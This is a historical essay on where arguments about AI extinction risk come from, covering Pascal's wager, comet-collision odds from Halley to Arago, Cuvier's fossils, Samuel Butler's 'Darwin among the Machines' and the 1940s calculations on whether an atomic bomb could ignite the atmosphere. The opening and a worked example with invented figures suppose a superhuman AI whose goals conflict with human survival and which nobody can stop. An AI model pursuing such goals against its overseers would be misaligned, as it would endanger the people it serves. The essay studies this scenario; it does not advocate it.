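# Scientific and religious origins of AI extinction-risk arguments: nuclear weapons, asteroids and early computing

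## Apocalypse, extinction and probability: the terms of the question

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity. They usually argue that people will build machines more capable than themselves, that these machines will pursue goals that conflict with human survival, and that nobody will manage to stop them. Many who accept this argument also estimate the probability of such a catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a chance of about 1 in 10 that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, in a table that Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* reproduces. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as a threat of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. No AI has ever destroyed a civilisation, so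 Ord had no past cases to count. Historians and critics disagree about where this way of arguing came from, and have proposed two quite different origins.

One proposed origin is religious. In Jewish, Christian and Muslim eschatology, the teaching about the last things, history moves towards a fixed end, a power greater than any human intervenes, and a judgement separates those who enter a new order from those who do not. Writers who argue that fears about AI descend from religion find the same story, in different words, in predictions about AI: a coming moment that changes everything, a machine with godlike abilities, and then either death for everyone or a life free of disease and scarcity.

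The other origin of these arguments is scientific. Eighteenth-century astronomers calculated the odds that a comet would strike the Earth. In 1942 physicists in the American bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and after the war analysts estimated the chance of nuclear accidents that had never happened. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about a machine that could design better machines. Researchers studying asteroid impacts and the climate after a nuclear war then developed ways to compare disasters and to value what a disaster would destroy. On this account, AI was a late addition to the hazards that scientists already knew how to quantify.

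### Apocalypse and extinction

In *X-Risk* (2020), the historian Thomas Moynihan argues that existential risk is a thoroughly modern idea, not religious prophecy in secular form. He starts by distinguishing apocalypse from extinction. An apocalypse, from the Greek for an unveiling, is an end of the present world that carries meaning or judgement, and a new order usually follows it. Human extinction is the death of the last human from natural or man-made causes. It has no purpose and nothing follows it for humans, though the rest of the universe carries on.

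In his chronicle of 1493, the German writer Hartmann Schedel set out to cover all of time, from the creation to the apocalypse. He believed he knew how history would end, and he thought it would end soon. Moynihan recounts in *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought* (2026) that the book ran to roughly three hundred pages and that Schedel left six blank ones for readers to record whatever history remained.

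In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a pandemic kills humanity, but plants and animals go on living. Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, considers it the first proper depiction of a catastrophe in which humans die out but the world continues.

Moynihan counts an idea as human extinction only if the loss is permanent. He therefore excludes Plato, who wrote that the human race had often perished and would perish again, but expected humans to return each time, in a past and future without limit. If imagining everybody dead were enough, the idea would date from some two thousand years earlier. Moynihan's date is right for the idea he defines, which is also the one modern writers on AI use, since they worry about a permanent loss.

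Moynihan also distinguishes prediction from prophecy. Someone who makes a prediction accepts that it may be wrong and that better information could correct it. A prophet offers certainty, which Moynihan thinks is a large part of the appeal. The distinction concerns what each kind of statement commits a speaker to, and people may not act accordingly. Believers may still change the date when the world fails to end, and forecasters may still hold to a prediction when the evidence goes against it.

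The distinction also does not divide writers into two groups, because the same writer can both fear a meaningless extinction by AI and look forward to a machine-made paradise. Humans have a future in that paradise, as they do after an apocalypse. So even if Moynihan is right that apocalypse and extinction are separate ideas, people could still have carried habits of thought from the older idea to the newer one.

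### Three sciences, and a debt to theology

According to Moynihan (2020), in *Existential risk and human extinction*, people could not think seriously about their own extinction until three sciences had developed.

Geoscience provided the evidence that species disappear for good. Before naturalists had compared fossils across continents, someone who found the bones of an unknown animal could reasonably suppose that it still lived somewhere or would come back. By 1800 the French naturalist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct prehistoric species. Demography, the study of populations, let people treat humanity as a single total that can rise or fall. As early as 1721 Montesquieu wrote about humanity dying out through infertility. Probability let people reason with numbers about uncertain events.

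The mathematics of probability came late. In the mid-sixteenth century the Italian physician and gambler Gerolamo Cardano treated each throw of a die as one of a full set of possible results, which he called the die's circuit. In letters of 1654, Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game according to each player's chance of winning. Thomas Bayes's essay on reasoning from evidence to probabilities appeared in 1763, after his death.

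Moynihan (2019) argues in *The intellectual discovery of human extinction* that these sciences were not enough, because people also had to stop believing that justice and value belong to the cosmos itself. Someone who thinks the universe guarantees the survival of whatever is good can study the same fossils without alarm.

Moynihan's most recent work complicates the contrast between science and religion. Aristotle had held that whatever is possible happens at some time, which rules out possibilities that have never yet come about. Medieval theologians rejected this because they wanted God to have been free to make a different world. Around 1300 John Duns Scotus defined a contingent event as one whose opposite could have been actual at that very moment, and William of Ockham imagined worlds that God had emptied of everything except a single object. Moynihan thinks that Cardano's circuit of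 the die needed Scotus's idea of simultaneous alternatives. He infers this from the order of the ideas, and evidence that Cardano had drawn on Scotus would strengthen the inference. If it holds, the scientific origins of extinction-risk arguments have a religious origin themselves, one unrelated to the end of the world.

Moynihan also has a stake in this history, because he worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on existential risk, while he was publishing much of it. *Elites Against Extinction*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, calls him the institute's "informal in-house historian" and objects that *X-Risk* never mentions eugenics. The objection doesn't undermine his dates or quotations, but it is a reason to check which predecessors he chose, since researchers will tend to prefer tracing their field to the Enlightenment over alternatives such as eugenics.

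### Where a probability comes from

The source of a probability estimate matters more for tracing the origins of these arguments than the philosophical dispute over what a probability is. Such estimates have three main sources.

The most familiar basis for a probability is a count of past events. If a hospital has recorded 10,000 births and 5,120 of the babies were boys, the staff can put the chance that the next baby is a boy at about 51%. Statisticians call this figure a base rate, the past frequency of a kind of event used to estimate its future frequency. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn held that a probability is only such a proportion.

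Counting runs into trouble with single events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a coin tossed exactly once, where counting gives heads a probability of either 0 or 1, however fair the coin. The result also depends on which group is counted. A man's chance of reaching 80 depends on whether an actuary counts him among men, non-smokers or professors. For human extinction, the choice makes an enormous difference. Counting the years *Homo sapiens* has existed gives no extinctions in something like 300,000 years, but counting all the animal species that ever lived shows that the great majority have died out. Neither group includes a species that built machines cleverer than itself. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who defended a strict frequency view, held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning for a single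 person, and by his standard the probability that AI kills everyone has no meaning either.

A probability can also come from a physical model. A radium atom has a chance of roughly 0.0004 of decaying in any one year, however old it is. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is therefore 0.9996 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.018, so its chance of decaying within that time is about 98%. Physicists measured the decay rate on huge numbers of atoms over short periods, and they use the theory of decay to extend the result to 10,000 years, far longer than anyone has observed a radium atom. The answer depends on the theory being right, and the chance that the theory or the calculation is wrong is called model uncertainty.

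Finally, a probability can express a degree of belief. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of a person who flips a coin and slaps it against their wrist. The coin has already landed, so when the person says "50% heads", the figure describes their ignorance. Philosophers have long measured such beliefs by betting. If 20 pence is the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 when an event happens, your degree of belief in the event is 20%.

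Betting also shows why beliefs should obey the rules of probability. Suppose a man prices tickets on horse A and horse B at 20 pence each, but asks only 30 pence for a ticket that pays if either wins. Someone can sell him the two single tickets for 40 pence, buy the joint ticket from him for 30, and keep 10 pence whichever horse wins.

A bet on the end of the world is harder to settle. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed one that would have paid him a million pounds, but he could hardly have spent the money if he had won. The usual solution is to define probability by the odds a person considers fair, whether or not any money changes hands. A larger problem remains, because beliefs that follow the rules of probability are consistent but can still be absurdly wrong. Bayes's mathematics describes how to revise a probability after learning something new, but not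 how to choose the initial one. For an event with no precedent, most of the dispute is about that initial probability.

### The probabilistic form

An argument has what the following sections call probabilistic form to the extent that it shows five features. The division into five is this reference's own tool, and the historians and philosophers named above do not use it. A short argument with invented figures shows how it works:

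> There is a 50% chance that somebody this century builds a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual task. If somebody does, there is a 40% chance that the machine's goals conflict with human survival. If its goals do conflict, there is a 50% chance that nobody stops it. So the chance that AI kills everyone this century is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%.

1. *A number for an unprecedented event.* The 10% refers to something that has never happened. A date for the Last Judgement is also a number, but it leaves no room for the possibility that the event does not occur.
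2. *A breakdown into steps.* The argument has three, and each figure after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A critic can now attack one step and leave the rest alone. The result is also quite sensitive: raise every figure by ten percentage points and the answer is 18%, lower them all by ten and it is just under 5%.
3. *Probability times loss.* The product is the expected loss. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance that all of them die comes to 800 million expected deaths, before anyone counts the generations that would never be born.
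4. *One scale for different hazards.* The 10% can sit in a column beside other dangers. In Ord's table, an asteroid or comet impact has about 1 chance in 1,000,000 of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, natural pandemics 1 in 10,000 and AI 1 in 10. The column looks uniform, although astronomers can count asteroids and nobody can count hostile superintelligences.
5. *Revision on evidence.* Suppose researchers observe something twice as likely in a world where AI will kill everyone as in a world where it will not. The odds move from 1 to 9 up to 2 to 9, and the 10% becomes about 18%. Evidence that pointed the other way would lower it.

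The revision in the last item follows a rule called conditioning. The new probability of a hypothesis $H$ is the old probability of $H$ given the evidence $E$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P_{\text{old}}(H \mid E) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(H \text{ and } E)}{P_{\text{old}}(E)}$$

Few people who worry about AI write out this calculation. An argument can still have the feature if its author says what evidence would change the number, and then revises the number when that evidence arrives.

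An argument can have some of these features without the others. Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that a person should wager on God's existence, because even a modest chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite stake. His argument multiplies a probability by a payoff, though its subject is wholly religious, and it has no separate steps or procedure for revision.

### What an ancestry could explain

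When a surgeon tells a patient that she has a 3% risk of dying in an operation, the subject, force and form of her fear have different origins, and explaining one does not explain the other two. The subject is the operation, which belongs to the history of surgery. The force comes more from the dread of death, which is far older than hospitals. The form, a percentage, comes from people who kept records of operations and counted the deaths.

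Disputes about AI often fail to separate the origins of an argument's emotional force, its method and its subject. A critic may well be right that talk of superintelligence moves people in the way that sermons on the Last Judgement did, but this does not explain how anyone came to multiply three conditional probabilities. Tracing the multiplication back to nuclear engineering, as a defender might, does not explain why some people find the conclusion so gripping. The subject, a machine that outdoes its makers, might have a separate source in fiction or early computing.

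The origin of an idea, whether religious or scientific, does not settle whether the idea is true.

Similarity is also weak evidence that one argument came from another, because people can arrive at similar ideas independently. Better evidence would be a record of transmission, such as a later writer citing an earlier one, people bringing a method from their old field into a new one, or somebody copying and adapting a calculation. For the form of AI risk arguments, the search for such a record has to begin with the astronomers and naturalists who first estimated the odds of the Earth's destruction.

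## Comets, fossils and the first extinction odds, 1650 to 1940

### Pascal's wager

Pascal left his wager on God's existence among notes that his friends published in 1670, eight years after his death. He thought that reason could not settle whether God exists. But people have to live either as believers or as unbelievers, so in his view everyone is already betting. Philosophers usually set out the bet as a table:

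| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Live as a believer | infinite happiness | a finite loss, *c* |
| Live as an unbeliever | a finite outcome, *a* | a finite gain, *b* |

If $p$ is the probability that God exists, the two ways of living have these expected values:

$$\text{belief: } p \times \infty - (1-p)\,c = \infty \qquad\qquad \text{unbelief: } p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

The second value is finite, so belief has the higher expected value whenever $p$ is above zero. The size of $p$ makes no difference, so a person who gives God a 50% chance gets the same advice as one who gives him one in a trillion, and only a disproof would change it. Denis Diderot objected that an imam could argue the same way for Islam. Tossing a coin and believing only on heads also has an infinite expected value, since half of infinity is still infinite, so the calculation doesn't favor sincere belief over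 this half-hearted policy. Some modern arguments that count trillions of future lives come close to the same difficulty.

Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole, two theologians in Pascal's circle, used the finite version of the idea in their *Logic* of 1662. They wrote that fear of a harm should depend on its probability as well as its size, and gave the example of people who are terrified of thunder, although lightning kills at most one person in two million. This applies expected loss to a natural hazard, in a chapter that goes on to discuss eternal salvation. So at least one of the five features of probabilistic form has partly religious roots.

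### Comets and the Flood

In 1694 the astronomer Edmond Halley told the Royal Society, England's scientific academy, that a collision with a comet could have caused Noah's Flood. He waited thirty years to publish the paper, partly for fear of offending the clergy. Moynihan writes in The Conversation (2019) that Halley thought comets had wiped out all the species of earlier worlds, and that human civilisation had returned after each disaster. Halley believed that only this return could morally justify the destruction.

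William Whiston, a clergyman and mathematician who later succeeded Isaac Newton at Cambridge, worked out the mechanism in more detail in 1696. He proposed that a comet had passed close to the Earth, that vapour from its atmosphere and tail had fallen as rain, and that the comet's gravity had cracked the crust and released water from below. He expected another comet to burn the Earth at the end of the present world.

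Whiston later identified the comet of the Flood with the great comet of 1680. Halley had estimated that this comet returned every 575 years, and seven such periods before 1680 lead to about 2346 BC, very near Whiston's date for the Flood. In *Cosmos*, the naturalist Alexander von Humboldt lists other events that people had matched to the comet's supposed visits, including the Trojan War, the destruction of Nineveh and the death of Julius Caesar. He also cites the astronomer Johann Encke, who calculated a period of 8,814 years. That period puts the comet's last visit before 1680 in about 7100 BC, so it could not have appeared at the Flood or any of the other events.

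Neither Halley nor Whiston gave any odds. They began with an event they accepted from scripture and looked for a physical cause. Still, an astronomer could check part of Whiston's theory by calculating an orbit, and that part was wrong.

### From the Paris scare to Arago's urn

By the 1770s astronomers were asking whether a comet might hit the Earth. Newton reportedly believed that Providence had arranged the orbits to rule this out. The French astronomer Jérôme Lalande disagreed in *Réflexions sur les Comètes qui peuvent approcher de la Terre* (1773). He had studied how the gravity of the planets changes the paths of comets and concluded that it could push one onto a course that crossed the Earth's, though he thought a collision extremely unlikely.

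Historians differ on whether Lalande summarised the paper to the Academy of Sciences that April or the meeting ended before he could. Either way, Parisians heard that an astronomer had called a collision possible, and many thought one was imminent. Voltaire wrote a letter mocking the panic. The authorities had the paper printed to calm people, but this only partly worked.

The mathematician Achille-Pierre Dionis du Séjour replied in 1775 with a treatise on the comets that can approach the Earth's orbit. He calculated how close the known comets could come and found that none threatened a collision. He also argued that a comet would pass too quickly to raise a destructive tide.

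In 1796 Pierre-Simon Laplace, the leading probability theorist of his time, wrote that a collision with a comet was very improbable in any one century, but that the small probabilities would accumulate over a great many centuries. He described seas leaving their beds, most people and animals drowned, and entire species destroyed. Moynihan notes that Laplace was still confident that civilisation would emerge again. The German astronomer Wilhelm Olbers suggested in 1802 that the asteroids were the remains of a shattered planet and, according to The Conversation, calculated how long it might be before the Earth met the same fate.

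The most precise odds followed another scare. Several newspapers had announced that a comet due in 1832 would strike the Earth and break it to pieces. The astronomer François Arago answered them in the yearbook of the Bureau des Longitudes, France's official astronomical office. Arago's essay, translated in *Unterhaltungen aus dem Gebiete der Naturkunde* (1837), gives the chance of a collision as 1 in 281 million, on three conditions:

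- astronomers have not yet worked out the comet's path;
- at its closest to the Sun, it will be nearer to the Sun than the Earth is;
- its solid core, or nucleus, has a quarter of the Earth's diameter.

Arago did not print the calculation, but a rough reconstruction comes out close to his answer. It uses a sphere centred on the Sun, with the Earth's orbit lying on its surface. A comet that comes inside the orbit must cross this sphere twice. To hit the Earth, the comet's centre has to pass within one and a quarter Earth radii of the Earth's centre, and a disc of that radius covers about one part in 1.4 billion of the sphere. Two crossings therefore give a chance of about 1 in 700 million. Many comets cross at a slant, which makes the Earth a larger target, and the Earth's own motion raises the chance a little more. If a comet's closest distance to the Sun is equally likely to fall anywhere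 inside the orbit, these corrections bring the chance to about 1 in 300 million.

The figure is a chance per comet, not per year, and it did not apply to the comet of 1832, whose orbit astronomers already knew. That comet would pass within four Earth radii of the Earth's orbit, but the Earth would not reach the spot until about a month later. Arago said that probabilities were quite superfluous in this case, and that the public misunderstood them so often that he had considered leaving the passage out. He also gave separate odds for the much larger cloud of gas around the nucleus. For an ordinary cloud, he counted 10 to 20 unlucky cases in 281 million, or between about 1 in 28 million and 1 in 14 million.

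Arago's figure of 1 in 281 million is the chance that the nucleus of an unknown comet would hit the Earth, not the chance of human extinction. He did ask his readers to suppose, for the moment, that a hit would kill the entire human race. Each person's risk of death from the comet would then equal the risk of drawing the one white ball from an urn of 281 million, and he thought any reasonable person would smile at such a danger. But he had no evidence that a collision would kill everyone, and some evidence that comets are very light. If the comet of 1770 had been as massive as the Earth, its pull would have lengthened the year by 2 hours and 53 minutes. Observations showed a change of less than four seconds, so the comet had well under a thousandth of the Earth's mass.

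To get from Arago's odds to an annual risk, one needs to know how many comets arrive. Mary Somerville, in *Mechanism of the heavens* (1831), counted 140 that had come inside the Earth's orbit in the previous century and had not been seen again. At that rate, Arago's odds imply one collision in about 200 million years. Over a billion years the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{200{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 99\%$$

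which is Laplace's point about accumulation. The estimate covers only comets that somebody noticed, and astronomers now count asteroids as well.

Arago's essay has several features of a probabilistic argument. It estimates the probability of an event that nobody had recorded, separates the chance of a collision from its effects, and drops the estimate once observations fix the orbit. Arago did not calculate expected deaths. With about a billion people alive in 1832, his assumptions would have given three or four for each new comet, but he wanted to reassure his readers and had no use for the calculation.

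Arago also used base rates to argue against T. Forster, an English doctor who had compiled a long catalogue of comets and the misfortunes that came with them, including epidemics, earthquakes and an illness among the cats of Westphalia. Arago pointed out that astronomers were by then finding more than two comets a year, so every disaster was bound to happen around the time of one. He compared Forster to a woman who saw carriages whenever she looked out of her window on a busy Paris street, and decided that she was making them pass.

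Later writers repeated Arago's odds. *On the Supposed Influence of Comets*, an English article of 1858, correctly applied them to "each individual comet". From the 1860s, astronomers could study the chemistry of comets through their light. According to Crovisier's French history of the subject, they found poisonous gases, including cyanogen and carbon monoxide, and the public began to fear poisoning more than a collision. Arago's odds were of little use in judging this new danger, because they concerned a small solid target, whereas a tail could stretch for millions of miles. Arago himself had thought that the Earth often picked up material from comets' tails.

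### Why nobody believed in lost species

A comet that killed every human would cause extinction, in Moynihan's sense, only if humans never came back. Most eighteenth-century writers assumed they would come back. When someone at a dinner party in the 1760s asked Diderot whether humans would die out, he said yes, but added that the two-legged animal called man would appear again after several million years.

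The Conversation traces this confidence to a belief that the universe contains as much life and value as it possibly can. Gottfried Leibniz held that nothing in the universe was barren or dead. If every planet were inhabited, the loss of one planet's people would matter little, and a British astronomer wrote in 1750 that the end of a world might matter no more than births and deaths do on Earth. Thomas Jefferson reasoned similarly about animals in the 1780s, when he denied that nature had ever let a species die out. Halley and the English scientist Robert Hooke had argued for prehistoric extinctions a century earlier, but few naturalists agreed.

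In 1796 Georges Cuvier compared the teeth and jaws of living elephants with fossils from Siberia and North America. He found that African and Indian elephants were separate species, and that the fossil animals, the mammoth and what he later named the mastodon, differed from both. Explorers might have missed a small surviving species, but they were unlikely to have missed one as large as an elephant. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) credits Cuvier's identification of these bones with ending most scientists' resistance to the idea that a species could go extinct.

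Cuvier's work made human extinction more credible but gave no odds for it. He had shown that species die out, but not how often, and he blamed sudden catastrophes that he could not date. In the 1830s geologists and astronomers turned to slow, steady causes, and Moynihan thinks this held back the study of great catastrophes for more than a century. The shift left a gap in the scientific origins of extinction-risk arguments. Arago could calculate the chance of a collision and Cuvier had evidence of extinction, but the fields that might have combined their work had largely lost interest in sudden disasters.

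The fossils did allow a looser argument from past cases. In his essay "The Extinction of Man", H. G. Wells reasoned that earlier dominant animals had fallen when they seemed most secure, and that humans had no reason to expect better. He called human extinction a "sober probability" but never estimated the odds.

### Samuel Butler's machines

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) made humans one more species with ancestors and competitors. In 1863 the geologist William King proposed that bones from the Neander valley in Germany belonged to an extinct species of human. The same year Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter called "Darwin among the Machines". Beard and Torres consider it the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines.

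Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life. Simple levers had developed into steam engines far faster than any animal had evolved, and small watches had descended from large clocks. Machines could not breed, but people bred them by building each generation from the best of the last, and were giving them more and more power to regulate themselves. Butler concluded that humans were creating their own successors and would end up as the inferior race.

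Butler thought machines would keep humans much as humans keep horses and dogs, rather than drive them extinct. He thought the machines would probably treat humans well, since they would still need people to tend them. The letter gives no odds, because Butler claimed that the machines' supremacy was only a matter of time and that no truly philosophical mind could doubt it. By Moynihan's distinction, this is closer to prophecy than to prediction, although Butler reasoned from Darwin rather than scripture.

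The letter ends with a call for war to the death against every machine. It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this. Two years later he wrote to the same newspaper with the opposite view, that machines are extra limbs people have added to their bodies.

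## Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, 1942 to 1979

In 1942, physicists in the American bomb project had to consider whether their bomb might destroy the world. Unlike the collision whose odds Arago had calculated, this was a disaster people could cause or prevent. The bomb would work by fission, in which heavy nuclei, such as those of uranium, split and release energy. Light nuclei can also release energy by joining together, or fusing, as they do in the Sun. Fusion needs great heat because nuclei are positively charged and repel each other. The bomb might produce enough heat to start fusion in the surrounding air. If that fusion heated the next layer of air enough to fuse as well, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

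### Teller's question at Berkeley

The worry that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere grew out of plans for a fusion bomb. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the physicist Edward Teller began pursuing one after Enrico Fermi suggested in 1941 that a fission explosion could ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In July 1942 Teller discussed the idea at Berkeley with a small group of theorists that included Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski.

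In a 1991 interview printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the science journalist John Horgan, Bethe said that Teller then came into the office and asked about the air, since nitrogen nuclei can also release energy when they collide. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, called it a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. While he was away, Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He remembered that Teller quickly agreed, as did Oppenheimer when he returned.

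Oppenheimer and Compton met at Compton's lakeside holiday house in Michigan. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the visit to the summer of 1942 and reports Compton's recollection that both men wanted more experiments before anyone could rule out a runaway reaction. The science writer Philip Ball, in Nautilus, gives the date as July 1943 and says Oppenheimer set out from Los Alamos. The earlier date fits better, because Bethe also put the episode in 1942 and Oppenheimer was reacting to a question that Teller had just raised at Berkeley.

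Bethe said in 1982 that he had not believed in the danger for a minute and would never have made the trip. But his confidence at the time relied on theory, because nobody had yet measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse.

The Germans had a vaguer version of the same fear. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and getting no definite answer. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, from Inside Science, quotes Speer's memoir, which describes Hitler as displeased that the Earth might become a glowing star under his rule. By then the German project was losing support for practical reasons.

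In July 1945, hours before the Trinity test of the first atomic bomb, Fermi offered bets on whether it would destroy the world. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, disliked the joke at first but later decided it had calmed people. Bethe said that during the test he never thought of the possibility and worried only about a component he had helped to design. When the flash lasted much longer than he had expected, James Conant, a chemist and senior administrator of the project, thought for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire.

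### The energy balance in LA-602

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the case against ignition in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report finished in August 1946. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier report in 1943, so LA-602 may not exactly match the reasoning that people relied on before Trinity. The three men made it a rule to exaggerate the danger wherever a point was uncertain.

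They began with the energy that fusion could add. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and its nuclei break up more easily than those of oxygen. The reaction they feared most turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus:

$$^{14}\text{N} + {}^{14}\text{N} \rightarrow {}^{24}\text{Mg} + \alpha + 17.7\ \text{MeV}$$

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" assumes that every reaction between nitrogen nuclei releases 17.7 MeV, although many would release less. An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit of energy suited to single nuclei.

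They also needed the reaction's cross-section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. In the absence of measurements they chose 2 barns, or 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, which is about the actual size of the target. This amounts to assuming that nuclei fuse whenever they touch. They tried the calculation in two ways. One kept the cross-section at 2 barns however slowly the nuclei were moving. The other reduced it steeply below about 8.5 MeV, the energy that nitrogen nuclei need to overcome their repulsion, in line with a theory by the physicist George Gamow. The average energy gained per second for each nitrogen nucleus is then

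$$\text{gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,N\,\overline{\sigma v} \times 17.7\ \text{MeV}$$

where $N$ is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, $\sigma$ is the cross-section and $v$ is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

They compared this gain with the energy that escapes. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the surrounding electrons, which emit X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy leaves the burning region instead of keeping the fire going. The electrons settle at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it, which is well below the temperature of the nuclei.

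The authors called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor:

$$\text{safety factor} = \frac{\text{energy radiated per second}}{\text{energy released by fusion per second}}$$

A fire can sustain itself only if this ratio falls below 1. With Gamow's correction, the ratio is in the thousands at lower temperatures. It shrinks as the air gets hotter, because faster nuclei overcome their repulsion more often while the electrons, which emit the radiation, heat up more slowly. Under the assumptions most favorable to ignition, the lowest calculated ratio was 1.6, near a temperature of 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. At that ratio, radiation would carry away 16 units of energy for every 10 that fusion released.

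A margin of 1.6 is narrow, and *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* describes this part of the result as disquieting. But a bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air to that temperature. The alpha particles from fusion would travel about 57 metres through air, so in a smaller fireball many would escape before heating anything. A sphere of air with that radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. Fission of one kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases some 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so heating the sphere to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms, even if all the energy went into the air. The paper estimates that at most 1% would be available. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram. The paper also warns that a fusion bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb of the same energy, since less of its output would turn into radiation inside the weapon.

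They identified one more safeguard. In a large enough fireball, X-rays would collide with fast electrons on the way out and take more energy from them, an effect related to the scattering for which Compton had won his Nobel Prize. This loss grows with the size of the fireball, so they expected it to stop a reaction that had somehow begun to spread.

In their summary they called a chain reaction in air impossible, but their last page is more cautious. They allowed that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going in air, though they considered this a remote possibility. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide harm through ground shock and radioactive contamination. They thought it unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread, but they asked for more work because their argument was complicated and lacked enough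 experimental support.

The safety factor in LA-602 is not a probability. Similarly, an engineer who designs a bridge to carry 1.6 times its heaviest expected load has not estimated the chance that it will collapse. The factor implies that the fire always goes out if the assumptions are right, but it doesn't measure how likely they are to be wrong. LA-602 acknowledges this model uncertainty in its sentence about another mode of burning but attaches no number to it. Converting the safety factor into odds would have required estimating the chance that the analysis had missed something. Researchers on existential risk later worked out a formula for including that chance.

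LA-602 therefore has some of the features of a modern risk argument. It examines an unprecedented catastrophe, breaks it down into conditions that critics could test separately, and identifies the evidence that would improve the estimate. But it gives no odds, so it lacks the calculation that people remember from modern arguments, which multiplies the odds by the number of people who would die.

In his 1947 official history of Los Alamos, David Hawkins expressed more confidence than appears on the report's last page. He wrote that science and common sense had assured the impossibility of ignition, though he allowed that a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth remained. Teller had written to Fermi in October 1945 that there was not the remotest possibility of a fusion bomb igniting the air. He added that the risk had been greater before Trinity, when physicists had to extrapolate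 further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the fusion bomb, so he had a reason to contrast earlier doubts with his present certainty. Still, his letter is a rare account from someone on the project of how the apparent risk changed as evidence came in.

### Bridgman's objection

In early 1946 the US Navy was preparing to test atomic bombs against ships in the Pacific and planned to explode at least one under water. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning expert on high pressures, wrote to Bethe that the explosion might start fusion in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but argued that people cannot imagine everything that might happen when they go far beyond their experience. He found the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" very weak. He was at least as worried that if people learned scientists had approved the tests on flimsy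 grounds, they might turn against science and suppress it.

Groves received a copy of the letter in March. That same week the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the bomb project, published a reply by Bethe (1946) to the many scientists who had raised the question. Bethe argued that most of a bomb's heat goes into its casing and other inert parts, leaving the surrounding air or water at roughly a million degrees. He put the centre of an ordinary star at about 20 million degrees. Even there, the fusion of hydrogen with carbon would take several million years to use up the carbon, which makes it at least 100 trillion times too slow for an explosion.

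Some of Bethe's correspondents had asked why the Sun can keep burning if the sea cannot. Bethe explained that radiation takes a very long time to get out of the Sun, whereas heat from a small hot spot in the ocean would escape almost at once. He also pointed out that stars contain all the common elements of air and water, and would have used up any that fused easily at the temperatures inside them. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' figures for those temperatures came from theory too. Reviewers of particle accelerators later used a similar argument from nature.

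Bethe had a good answer to Bridgman's point about unknown territory, which was that the nuclei around a bomb would move more slowly than those physicists fired at targets in laboratories. He agreed that nobody should trust existing theory at much higher energies, where new phenomena were bound to appear, but he was extrapolating to lower energies, where experiments had confirmed the theory for light nuclei. The main danger was a resonance, an energy at which a reaction becomes much more likely. Bethe had allowed for the strongest possible resonance and still found the reaction many powers of ten too weak.

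Bethe answered Bridgman's concern about the physics better than his objection of principle. Bridgman wanted to know what could justify any risk at all of so great a loss, and Bethe argued that there was no risk. Bethe still thought a fresh calculation would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested a more advanced bomb. He considered nuclear war an immeasurably greater danger than an error in the physics.

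### Three in a million

The odds that people now associate with Trinity first appeared in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, in an interview with Compton by the Nobel Prize-winning novelist Pearl S. Buck. In her account, Compton said he would stop the project if calculation put the odds of vaporising the Earth at "more than approximately three in one million". Buck then wrote, "Calculation proved the figures slightly less". Three in a million is therefore the limit that Compton supposedly set, and Buck never gave the calculated figure.

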